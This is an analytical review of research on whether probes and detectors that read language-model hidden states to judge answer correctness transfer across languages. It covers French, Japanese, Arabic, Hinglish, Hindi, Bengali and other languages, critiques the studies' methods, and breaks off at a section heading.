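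A model often answers a question correctly in one language but incorrectly in another. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of a set of factual questions correctly in English but only 14% in Japanese, so at least 24% of the questions must have different correctness labels in the two languages.

Probes trained on such labels detect a correctness signal that often carries over between languages, though the losses range from negligible to severe. It is harder to tell whether the signal reflects a judgement of the answer or only the model's uncertainty and the difficulty of the question.

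### A probe trained on French answers

Kyriakou and colleagues used two collections of questions with parallel translations. MKQA supplied 5,237 factual questions. Global-MMLU is a translated multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, and they kept the 4,215 questions that make sense without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B gave short answers, and GPT-4.1 or its smaller version labelled each one by comparing it with reference answers. In a sample that native speakers also labelled, the automatic labels matched theirs 90.3% of the time. The automatic labels were least reliable in Japanese, where only 62% of the correct answers were marked as correct.

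The probe uses a weighted average of all layers instead of a single layer chosen in advance:

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

p(correct) = σ(v · h̄ + b)

Here h₁ to h_L are the hidden states of one token at layers 1 to L. The weights α are positive and sum to 1, and training sets them together with the vector v and the constant b. Before averaging, Kyriakou and colleagues rescaled the numbers at each layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the French training questions. They used the French means and standard deviations for the other languages too, so the probe received no information about a new language, labelled or unlabelled.

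The table gives the AUROC of the French probe at the last token of the answer. The numbers in brackets are for probes trained in the test language.

| Test language | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU | Qwen, MKQA | Qwen, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.82) | (0.76) | (0.82) | (0.78) |
| Spanish | 0.77 (0.81) | 0.78 (0.78) | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.74 (0.77) |
| English | 0.76 (0.78) | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.76) |
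| Polish | 0.74 (0.79) | 0.77 (0.76) | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.75 (0.79) |
| Russian | 0.78 (0.83) | 0.73 (0.79) | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.72 (0.80) |
| Japanese | 0.77 (0.80) | 0.72 (0.73) | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.72 (0.79) |

Averaged over the 20 comparisons, a probe trained on French scores 0.75 and one trained on the test language scores 0.79, so the French probe keeps most of the advantage over guessing.

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, broadly declines with linguistic distance from the training language. The French results fit this loosely. The probe trained on French scores lower than each language's own probe, by 0.02 on Spanish, 0.04 to 0.05 on English, Polish and Russian, and about 0.09 on Japanese. But most of the Japanese gap comes from one case, Qwen on MKQA, and without it the average gap for Japanese is 0.04.

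Probes trained on English show the pattern more clearly, losing an average of 0.03 on French, 0.04 on Spanish, 0.06 on Polish, 0.07 on Russian and 0.08 on Japanese. However, the models' average accuracy falls in the same order, from 24% in French to 16% in Japanese, so the effect of linguistic distance is hard to separate from how well a model handles each language. All six languages also have plenty of training data. Datta and colleagues report English-trained detectors that failed on languages with less.

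Qwen could still have a shared direction despite the poor Japanese result. A difference-of-means probe, also built from French answers, scored 0.83 on the same Japanese answers, although it scored only 0.52 on Japanese Global-MMLU. In Llama, the French probe worked on Japanese MKQA, but the English probe scored 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the Japanese probe. Training on a single language may have missed a direction that the languages share.

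### The layers that matter

At the answer token, the learned weights were low for the early layers and higher for the middle ones. These weights varied less between training languages than between training runs with different random seeds.

Learned weights can be misleading because neighbouring layers contain much the same information. Kyriakou and colleagues therefore disabled three adjacent layers at a time, either setting their weights to zero or shuffling their contributions between questions. Disabling middle layers made the probe worse, while disabling late layers sometimes improved transfer, probably because the probe had picked up features specific to French there. A probe with equal weights on all layers performed about as well and depended on the same layers, so the reliance on the middle layers is not a by-product of the learned weights.

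This agrees with the premise probes of Xiao and colleagues, which also transferred poorly in the earliest layers. But these interventions change only the probe's input, so they aren't evidence that the model itself relies on the middle layers' signal.

### Ranking and calibration

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can read the probe's score as a probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct. Kyriakou and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated probe. They sorted the answers into ten bins by score and averaged the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

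The French probe's error on French answers was between 0.11 and 0.16. Its error on other languages didn't track their distance from French. For Llama on MKQA, the error was 0.11 on Russian, 0.15 on Polish, 0.16 on English, 0.49 on Japanese and 0.54 on Spanish. The probe ranked the Spanish answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its scores for them were useless as probabilities.

Kyriakou and colleagues attribute this difference between ranking and calibration to changes in the model's hidden states and accuracy. Hidden states become less similar as languages become more distant, which harms ranking. Calibration depends more on whether the model is right equally often in both languages, because a probe trained where a quarter of the answers are correct will tend to predict that same rate in other languages. Across all language pairs, they find that calibration transfers best when the model's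 accuracy is similar in both languages.

This can't explain the Spanish result, since Llama answered 27% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 24% in Spanish. The more likely cause is a constant offset that raises every score without changing the ranking, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Its size depends only on how the languages' averages differ along v, so a closely related language could have a larger offset than a distant one.

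Which remedy works depends on the cause. A mean shift can remove a constant offset in v · h̄ + b, but temperature scaling, one of the recalibration methods Kyriakou and colleagues suggest, can't, because it divides every value by the same number.

The calibration error is also hard to interpret without AUROC. A method that gives every answer a score of zero has an average error of only 0.17 for Qwen on MKQA, because the model is right 17% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

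### English and Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found larger losses between English and Arabic. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and an Arabic translation they corrected by hand. After they removed questions that didn't translate well, 772 remained in each language. Six open models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as hallucinated (factually wrong) or not. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 91% of a sample. Replies such as "I don't know" counted as not hallucinated, so a detector could do well partly by recognising those replies.

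The detector uses measurements of how the hidden states change between layers, rather than the hidden states themselves. Alansari and colleagues selected every second layer and compared each with the next selected one, using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, and a distance between distributions. They averaged these measurements over the tokens of the answer. They added similar measurements of the model's attention, along with statistics on the probabilities of the generated tokens, and trained a small neural network on the result.

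These features limit what the experiment can show about a shared truth direction. If the Arabic hidden states were a copy of the English ones, rotated in the same way at every layer, the angles between layers would be identical in the two languages, even if their truth directions were at right angles to each other. Successful transfer would therefore show that wrong answers involve similar amounts of change between layers in both languages, which is a weaker similarity than a shared truth direction.

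The table gives AUROC for each model, averaged over six training runs.

| Model | English test, English detector | English test, Arabic detector | Arabic test, Arabic detector | Arabic test, English detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
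| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

When the detector is trained on the other language, average AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.58 on English and from 0.75 to 0.63 on Arabic. Alansari and colleagues report that AUROC falls for every model, but Phi-4-mini shows no drop from English to Arabic. SILMA's scores below 0.5 do not necessarily mean that its signal reverses, because the test set has fewer than 200 answers and an uninformative detector could score this far below 0.5 by chance.

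Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly for Arabic, such as ALLaM and SILMA, align Arabic and English less well than broadly multilingual models do. Aya, which is multilingual, fits this pattern only from English to Arabic, where it loses 0.03. It loses 0.26 from Arabic to English.

A strict zero-shot test might have given worse results. For the tests across languages, Alansari and colleagues normalised the training and test features separately, ranking each feature's values within each set and mapping the ranks onto a standard bell curve. This removes any consistent difference between Arabic and English in a feature's level or spread. They did this because token probabilities are systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic, so a scale fitted to English would distort them.

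The normalisation requires a batch of unlabelled answers in the new language, and here that batch was the test set. It also removes part of the difference between languages that the experiment is supposed to measure. Kyriakou and colleagues used their probe without this normalisation, but the two studies differ too much in languages, questions and features to compare their losses directly.

### Hindi mixed with English

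People often mix languages within a sentence, and *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* tests whether a probe trained on a single language still works on such text. It uses 1,190 English, 2,242 Hindi and 2,242 Hinglish questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. The Hinglish versions replace Hindi content words with English ones, with a target of 40%. The table shows AUROC on Hinglish at the last token of the answer.

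| Model | Hindi probe | English probe | Hinglish probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.963 | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.981 |

The probes work on the mixed Hinglish text, but the English probes do better on it than on English itself, where they score 0.81 for Llama, 0.89 for Mistral and 0.84 for Qwen. This would be unlikely if they were transferring an English judgement of truth with some loss, which suggests that the Hinglish labels are easier to predict for some other reason.

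The labelling method is one possible reason why a probe from any language does so well. An answer counted as faithful if enough of its words matched the reference answer. By this measure, Mistral was faithful on 61% of the English questions but on only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones, even though the prompt included the passage with the answer. Qwen fell from 82% to 3%. A correct Hindi answer that uses different wording can fail this test, whereas a number or date is more likely to match exactly. If the few answers that pass are mostly numbers and dates, a probe could succeed by recognising the type of answer, though this is a conjecture.

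Llama's results are the most reliable because 24% of its Hindi and Hinglish answers counted as faithful. But the repeated questions give the Hindi probe an advantage even in these results, so the English probe's score of 0.924 is better evidence of transfer between languages.

### French, Bangla and Amharic

*MultiHaluDet* covers languages with much less training data, but the model under study doesn't write the answers. The datasets are HaluEval, which has 10,000 items labeled for hallucination, and a version of the quiz dataset TriviaQA. Each TriviaQA question appears once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that often hallucinates. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions and answers, and the translations kept the English labels.

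The detector uses summary statistics of the hidden states at 32 layers, such as their length, spread and share of near-zero values, along with measures of the next-token probabilities. A neural network processes these features, and an ensemble of six other classifiers makes the prediction. The detector's AUROC falls steadily as a language's share of training data shrinks.

| Language | HaluEval, Mistral-7B | HaluEval, Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B |
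|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.949 |
| Bangla | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.863 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.734 |

These results don't establish zero-shot transfer, although *MultiHaluDet* presents them as cross-lingual generalization. Showing zero-shot transfer would require training the detector on English alone and then applying it to the other languages, and the method description includes no such stage. Instead, the paper combines the English data and the translations into one evaluation set and reports five-fold cross-validation, in which the detector trains on four fifths of the data and predicts the rest. The paper's claim that the method needs no language-specific fine-tuning refers to the language model, so the detector could still have been trained on labelled French, Bangla and Amharic examples.

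The results therefore support only the weakest of the four claims about a shared representation, which is that each language's hidden states contain information about whether a supplied answer is correct.

### Could the probes be detecting easy questions?

A model is more likely to be right about famous people and events than about obscure ones. A probe can therefore predict correctness by detecting how familiar the subject is, without using any information about the answer. Translating a question doesn't change its subject, so the probe can use the same cue in every language.

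A probe could score well in two languages by detecting only whether a question is easy. Suppose that 30% of the questions are easy, and that the model correctly answers 60% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones in French, and 35% and 3% in Japanese. Its overall accuracy is then 21.5% in French and 12.6% in Japanese, close to what Kyriakou and colleagues measured. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.84 in French and 0.81 in Japanese, which is at least as high as real probes average.

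The type of answer could have the same effect. Of the MKQA questions, 3,347 ask for an entity such as a person or a place, 943 for a date and 512 for a number. The models also received different instructions for these types. If a model answers date questions correctly more often than entity questions, a probe can predict whether an answer will be correct from the question type, which is the same in every translation.

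Much of the signal could come from the question. At the last token of the question, before the model has generated an answer, the French probe of Kyriakou and colleagues has an average AUROC of 0.68 on the other five languages, compared with 0.75 at the end of the answer. About 70% of its advantage over guessing is therefore already present at the end of the question. In the Hinglish study, the transferred probes average 0.92 at the end of the prompt and 0.95 at the end of the answer.

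Some of this early signal may concern the answer, because the hidden state can already contain what the model is about to write. But the early signal is also the part that transfers best. Probes trained in the test language average 0.70 at the end of the question and 0.79 at the end of the answer, and the French probe scores 0.02 lower at the end of the question and 0.05 lower at the end of the answer. The gain between the two positions is 0.09 with a language's own probe and 0.07 with the French one. The French probe's gain is small, but it is the best evidence in the study that something about the answer itself carries over.

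Even this gain could reflect hesitation, which can also be measured from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens it generates. Kyriakou and colleagues also ranked the answers by the average of these probabilities, which requires no training. Over the same 20 comparisons, this method's AUROC averages 0.77, slightly above the French probe's 0.75. The probabilities were badly calibrated, but on average the probe ranks answers no better than they do.

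An ablation by Alansari and colleagues suggests that models differ in how much of this signal comes from token probabilities. In Ministral, a detector trained and tested in English on token probabilities alone scored 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the full detector. In Qwen2.5, it scored 0.55 compared with 0.70, so most of the signal came from something else. Ablating layers, as Kyriakou and colleagues did, can't show whether the signal reflects the difficulty of a question or the correctness of an answer, because middle layers could represent either.

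Alansari and colleagues also tested their English detectors on HalluScore, a set of questions written independently in Arabic, so the detectors could not rely on recognising particular questions from training. AUROC averaged 0.65, about the same as the 0.63 on the Arabic translation of TruthfulQA, so the transfer they observed does not require shared questions. Familiarity in general could still explain it, since models also find some of the new questions easier than others. The HalluScore results are also noisy, because most of the models hallucinated on nearly all the questions.

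The TriviaQA design in *MultiHaluDet* is the strictest control for question difficulty. Each question appears with both a right and a wrong answer, so the question alone can't predict the label, and the AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 in Amharic must come from the answers. But the right answers come from the original dataset and the wrong ones from Gemma, so the detector could be recognising an answer's source from differences in length or style that might survive translation. The study also doesn't show zero-shot transfer, so its control can't rule out difficulty as the explanation for probes that do transfer.

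A better test would combine the two approaches by sampling several answers to each question from the same model, keeping the questions with both right and wrong answers, and checking whether a probe trained on French scores the right ones higher. Each comparison would be between answers to the same question in the same language, so question difficulty and any constant offset between languages would not affect the result. Comparing answers that have the same length and that the model gave similar probabilities would also reduce the influence of style and hesitation.

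## Is the truth signal weaker in languages with little training data?

Probes that predict whether a statement is true often perform much worse in low-resource languages, at least in small models. The drop is smaller for detectors of a model's own mistakes, provided they are trained on examples in the language being tested. It is less certain how much of either result reflects the signal itself, because lucky guesses, translation errors and the way researchers split their data also affect the scores.

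### City statements in sixteen languages

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made an early broad comparison in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*. They used three models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and two from Google's Gemma family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They counted English, German, French, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and Indonesian as high-resource languages, and Oriya, Hindi, Burmese, Hawaiian, Kannada, Tamil, Telugu, Kazakh and Turkmen as low-resource ones.

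For their truth task, they used Google Translate to translate Cities, Marks and Tegmark's set of 1,496 statements about which country a city is in. For each language and layer, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the statements and tested it on the rest. A second dataset, Opinion, consists of 1,000 hotel reviews labelled positive or negative. It tests sentiment rather than truth, but the gap between languages appeared there too, so the gap may not be specific to truth.

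The table shows average accuracy on Cities in the final layer, with the languages grouped by resources and script. The last column covers Oriya, Hindi, Burmese, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu, whose scripts all descend from Brahmi, an ancient Indian script.

| Model | Five high-resource languages in Latin script | Chinese and Russian | Hawaiian and Turkmen (Latin script) | Kazakh (Cyrillic) | Six low-resource languages in Brahmic scripts |
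|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 97% | 78% | 61% | 66% | 55% |
| Gemma-7B | 99% | 85% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen-0.5B | 79% | 61% | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 92% | 71% | 58% | 44% | 42% |
| Qwen-7B | 98% | 88% | 66% | 67% | 44% |

Larger models don't reliably narrow the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. In Gemma, the difference between the two averages shrinks from 34 points in the smaller model to 23 in the larger one. In Qwen it grows from 31 to 44, because the high-resource languages improve with size and most of the others barely do.

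The amount of training text can't fully explain the differences between languages. Qwen-7B scores 88% on Chinese and 98% on French, although Alibaba trained it on a lot of Chinese text. It also scores 65% on Hawaiian but only 50% on Hindi, which has far more text online. French and Hawaiian use Latin script, in which a city usually keeps its English spelling, so the model may recognise names it learned from English text. But script can't fully explain the scores either, since Gemma-7B's best score on a low-resource language is 81% on Burmese, which doesn't use Latin script.

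Li and colleagues also report that accuracy in high-resource languages rises with depth, as it does in English, and peaks around layer 11, while in low-resource languages it stays flat or rises only slightly. A probe that detects no signal at any layer would also produce a flat curve near chance, so such a curve doesn't necessarily mean that the model processes these languages differently.

### Scores worse than guessing

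Half of the statements in Cities are true, so random guessing should score about 50%. The probe on Qwen-0.5B scores 33% on Burmese. With about 300 test statements, the standard deviation of a score from guessing is only 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

Li and colleagues don't explain these scores, but the dataset's design may be the cause. Marks and Tegmark wrote two statements about each city, one true and one false. If the split between training and test data is random, about 80% of the test statements have their counterpart in the training data. A probe that can't detect truth can still memorise its training labels. If it memorises that one statement about Lyon is true, it will tend to label the other, false statement about Lyon true as well.

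If this is right, scores of 40% and 50% both mean the probe found little information about truth. The same effect could hide a weak signal in languages that score around 60%. Keeping both statements about a city in the same part of the data would remove the problem.

### Do dissimilar probes mean dissimilar directions?

Li and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of probes for different languages. In Qwen-1.8B on the Opinion task, the German and French vectors had a similarity above 0.6 with the English vector in most layers. For low-resource languages, the similarity was typically below 0.3, both with one another and with high-resource languages. The pattern was similar in Cities.

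Noisy probes would produce the same pattern even if all the languages shared one direction. Suppose that each probe finds the shared direction, with length 1, plus a random error of length e. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly at right angles to the shared direction and to each other, so the similarity between two probes is about

1 / √((1 + e₁²)(1 + e₂²))

If the errors have length 0.5 in high-resource languages and 2 in low-resource ones, the similarity is 0.8 between two high-resource languages, 0.4 between a high- and a low-resource language, and 0.2 between two low-resource languages. Probes that score near chance are probably mostly error. Training two probes on separate halves of one language's data and comparing them would show how much of the difference is noise.

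### Wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast models' answers and detectors of wrong answers get worse in languages with less training data. It tests instruction-tuned Mistral models (7 and 24 billion parameters) and Llama models (8 and 70 billion) in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

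The short factual questions come from mTREx, a dataset built for the study. It has about 2,400 to 2,500 questions of each of three types: the capital of a place, the country a place is in, and a place's official language. GPT-4o-mini translated the names from English. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Llama-70B correctly answers Mertzon in English and German, but wrongly answers Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. The study also used about 2,500 science questions and 2,500 humanities questions from Global-MMLU, a benchmark with four answer options per question and no Urdu version.

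The detector is a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Its input is the final layer's output when the model generates the first token of its answer. Datta and colleagues trained one version on the test language, one on English alone and one on all the languages combined. The table shows results on mTREx, averaged over the four models and three question types.

| Language | Correct answers | AUROC, own-language detector | AUROC, English detector | AUROC, pooled detector |
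|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| German | 63% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 36% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Bengali | 29% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Urdu | 30% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The share of correct answers falls by more than half in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, while the detectors trained in those languages lose only 0.03 to 0.05. They also do better than SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree. SelfCheckGPT averages 0.72 on the English questions, lower than the hidden-state detector's average in any of the five languages. But SelfCheckGPT is at a disadvantage because it doesn't learn from labelled answers.

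The fall in correct answers is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. In samples of 50 answers, human judges agreed with this rule 95% of the time in English, but between 78% and 96% of the time in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, depending on the question type. Most of the errors were correct answers marked wrong because their spelling differed from the reference.

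Detection may also get easier as the model gets worse. If the only Bengali questions a model can answer are about famous places, a detector can score well by recognising those places. Some of the scores are noisy. Mistral-7B answers 5% of the country questions correctly in Bengali, which leaves about 25 correct answers in a test set of 500, and the AUROC varies by about 0.05 between random splits.

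### A ratio for comparing the two losses

To compare the two declines, Datta and colleagues define a ratio for each language L:

log₁₀( |accuracy(English) − accuracy(L)| / |AUROC(English) − AUROC(L)| )

For Llama-70B on capitals, accuracy falls from 86 in English to 37 in Bengali, and the AUROC of the own-language detector falls from 80 to 69, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy therefore falls about 4.5 times as far as AUROC (a log ratio of log₁₀(49/11), or about 0.65).

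However, accuracy on open questions can fall to almost 0, whereas a detector that only guesses has an AUROC of 50. Llama-70B's accuracy fell by 57% of the possible drop (49 of 86 points), and the detector's AUROC fell by 37% (11 of 30 points). By this measure, accuracy declined about 1.5 times as much.

Because the formula uses absolute values, it also counts a gain in AUROC as a loss. For German country questions, the AUROC of the detector for Llama-70B rises from 87 to 94, but the ratio is the same as if it had dropped to 80.

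Very small differences in AUROC make the ratio large. The detector for Mistral-24B scores 76 on English capitals and 77 on Bengali ones, while accuracy falls from 80 to 29. The ratio of 1.71 is among the highest, and Datta and colleagues cite it as evidence of stability. A difference of two points would have given 1.41, and no difference would have left the ratio undefined. AUROC typically varies by about two points between random splits, so the exact ratio means little.

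### Lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests

On Global-MMLU, the detectors' average AUROC falls from 0.79 in English to 0.64 in Bengali, while the models' accuracy falls from 64% to 42%. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 25%, so the detectors' advantage over guessing shrinks by 52% and the models' by 57%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the signal is weaker in Bengali. In a multiple-choice test, a model that doesn't know the answer is still right a quarter of the time, and a detector can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, so that its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4. A detector that always recognises whether the model knows the answer would rank the known answers above all the wrong ones. Lucky guesses would tie with the wrong answers, so its AUROC would be

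(1 + k/a) / 2

The table compares this ceiling with the measured averages.

| Language | Accuracy | Ceiling on AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| German | 55% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 44% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 42% | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The measured AUROC is between 0.11 and 0.13 below the ceiling in every language. The calculation is approximate because real models can often rule out some of the options, but lucky guesses alone could account for nearly all of the decline. Lucky guesses matter much less on mTREx, where a model that doesn't know the answer is rarely right. This may be why detectors seem so much more stable there.

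### Why do English-trained detectors fail on mTREx?

The English detectors lose between 0.19 and 0.24 on mTREx compared with detectors trained in the test language. In the study by Kyriakou and colleagues, a probe trained on French lost only about 0.04 on average. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Datta and colleagues used only the final layer, and Xiao and colleagues also found weaker transfer in the last layers. The detector used by Datta and colleagues reads the first token of the answer, before the model has written the rest. It is also non-linear, so it may fit more details specific to English. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are distant from English and have less training data than the languages in the French study. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

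However, the same English detectors transfer well on Global-MMLU. They average 0.74 on German, 0.65 on Hindi and 0.61 on Bengali, 0.01 to 0.03 below detectors trained in those languages. The French probe also lost about 0.03 on Global-MMLU, so the two studies disagree only about short factual questions. Datta and colleagues used the same layer, token, type of detector and languages for both benchmarks, so these factors can't explain the failure on mTREx unless they interact with the kind of answer.

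One possible explanation is that the final layer mainly represents the token the model is about to write. On Global-MMLU this is the letter A, B, C or D in every language, while on mTREx it is the beginning of a name, often in another script. An English detector could learn which names tend to be correct answers, but this would not help once the names are in Bengali. Learning which names are often correct could also explain part of the high AUROC within each language, especially for country questions, where the same answers occur often.

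This is a conjecture, but the German results fit it. The English detector scores about 0.09 lower than a German one on capitals, many of which have the same name in both languages. It scores 0.19 lower on official languages and 0.32 lower on countries, whose names often differ. Training a classifier on only the model's answer, not its hidden states, would help test the explanation.

Using more of the answer helps only partly. For the three smaller models, Datta and colleagues also averaged the final layer's output over up to ten tokens. The English detector's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 on German, from 0.57 to 0.63 on Hindi and from 0.54 to 0.64 on Urdu, but barely changed on Bengali, at 0.59. Detectors trained in those languages scored between 0.81 and 0.85 with the same averaging.

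Datta and colleagues illustrate the failure with a one-dimensional example. In English, wrong answers lie around −5 and correct ones around 5, while in Urdu wrong answers lie around 10 and correct ones around −10. Correct and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but the English threshold gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong. Because the order is reversed, the English detector would have an AUROC near 0 on Urdu. The measured average is 0.54, however, which suggests that the English detector's direction has little to do with correctness in Urdu, as in the earlier example of a language rotated by 90 degrees.

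Pooled training restores almost all of the lost performance, but this doesn't show that the languages share a direction. The detector's hidden layer could learn a separate rule for each language. Even a linear detector could add several unrelated directions, as long as each language's answers vary little along the other languages' directions. The pooled detector also does no better than the own-language detectors, despite having about five times as many training examples. If all the languages carried the same signal, the extra examples might have helped, unless 2,000 were already enough.

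### Truth scores from the model's own probabilities

A weak probe may be the result of poor training, so it is useful to have a measure that needs no probe. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, ask how probable a model finds a statement y after an instruction describing factual statements, and again after one describing non-factual statements. The score is the difference

E(y) = log q(y | factual) − log q(y | non-factual)

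where q is the model's probability. They divide by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of instructions. Subtracting removes influences that affect both probabilities equally, such as rare words.

The study tested 12 pairs of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each consisting of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. The statements came from a version of Xiao and colleagues' true-false dataset with Hindi in place of Indonesian. The AUROC averaged 0.78 in English, between 0.70 and 0.73 in French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, 0.60 in Thai and 0.58 in Hindi. None of the nine other methods did well in Hindi or Thai. The best, which compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" after the model is asked whether the statement is true, reached 0.64 in Hindi and 0.63 in Thai. The weakness is therefore not specific to one way of scoring statements,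 but all these methods depend on the model's output probabilities, so the hidden states could still contain information that is lost when the model produces its output.

Calibration error alone would not have revealed the problem, because the contrastive method's expected calibration error was lower in Hindi and Thai (0.06 in both) than in English (0.16). Srey and colleagues attribute the lower error partly to scores clustering near 0.5, which is also the share of statements that are true.

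### How large is the gap in the answers?

Calvo Figueras and colleagues found a smaller gap between languages than expected, but on questions about common misconceptions, the gap is small by only one of their automatic measures. That measure is the share of the model's total probability for the reference answers that goes to the correct ones. For models trained to follow instructions, the average share was 58% in English and 52% in Basque. When another language model judged the answers they wrote, the average fell from 77% in English to 55% in Basque.

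The second measure is more trustworthy because it agreed better with human judges, although the agreement was weakest in Basque. The human judges also found a large gap between English and Basque for some models. They rated Llama-3-8B's answers truthful on 67 of 100 questions in English and 34 in Basque, while Gemma-2-27B fell only from 73 to 62.

Base models, which have no training in following instructions, appeared more truthful in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English because they more often gave replies such as "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as truthful. In Basque they rarely avoided the question and instead repeated misconceptions. For example, all of them claimed that cutting an earthworm in half produces two earthworms.

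### Possible causes

Models that do poorly on translated tests still have the facts, although missing knowledge would be the simplest explanation for weak results. Gemma-7B's probe scores 99% on the English versions of the same city statements, and Llama-70B correctly names the capital of Irion County when asked in English. These models fail to connect a question in Hindi or Oriya with facts they use in English. They may lack facts that appear only in low-resource text, but tests translated from English rarely cover those.

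In some cases, a weak truth signal may reflect poor comprehension of the language. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scores 87% on a four-option reading test in English but 43% in Hindi, and its contrastive score separates true from false Hindi statements with an AUROC of only 0.51. The 4-billion-parameter version scores 65% on the Hindi reading test, but its AUROC is still only 0.57, so poor comprehension may not be the only problem.

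Fragmented tokenization could also contribute. Tokenizers split text in poorly covered languages into many small pieces, and the model has to combine the pieces of a place's name before it can retrieve facts about the place. Datta and colleagues found lower accuracy in languages with more tokens per byte of text, notably Bengali and Urdu. This measure understates the problem, because a Bengali letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. But languages with inefficient tokenization also tend to have less training data, so comparing five languages can't separate the two causes. The Cities results suggest that both matter. Qwen-7B scores 98% on Spanish but only 65% on Hawaiian, which also uses Latin script but has less training data. It scores even lower on Hindi, which has more training data than Hawaiian but uses a different script.

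Poor translation lowers scores when a statement keeps its English label but no longer means the same thing. If half the statements are true and translation reverses the truth of a share e of the statements, even a perfect probe's AUROC falls to 1 − e. If translation were the only cause of the Amharic scores of 0.76 to 0.79 in one part of *MultiHaluDet*, more than a fifth of the labels would have to be wrong. In Bangla, AUROC fell below 0.90 even though native speakers among the researchers checked the translations.

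Calvo Figueras and colleagues found no significant difference in judged answers between questions translated by professionals and those translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Basque, the average scores were 55% and 56%. That result covers answers in four languages of Spain, and Google Translate may make far more errors in Oriya or Turkmen.

Weak alignment would mean that the model evaluates a statement differently in Hindi than in English even though it has the relevant knowledge. Srey and colleagues tested whether a stronger link to English helps. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to move each Hindi statement's contrastive score towards the original model's score for its English translation. They used no truth labels and tested on statements held back from training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71, which closed 44% of the gap to English. The smaller model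 improved only from 0.51 to 0.57.

The result depended on what the training matched. When training matched both probabilities to their English values, instead of only the difference between them, Hindi hardly changed and German fell from 0.85 to 0.76 in the larger model. Matching only the difference lets the model assign Hindi sentences a higher or lower overall probability than English ones.

The improvement is consistent with weak alignment, but the English scores also work as approximate truth labels. They separate true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.88, so the fine-tuned model could have learned to classify Hindi statements on each topic without connecting them to its English knowledge. The researchers trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each topic, which makes this kind of topic-specific learning easier. Testing an adapter on a topic it wasn't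 trained on would help tell the two explanations apart.

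## Do languages share one truth direction, or does each hold truth in its own orientation?

Languages seem to at least partly share a truth direction in the middle layers, but existing measurements don't show how closely their separate directions agree. The most detailed study rotates the hidden states of other languages to match the English ones. This improves models' true-or-false judgments, especially in small models, but the improvement has more than one possible explanation.

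### Shared, shifted or rotated

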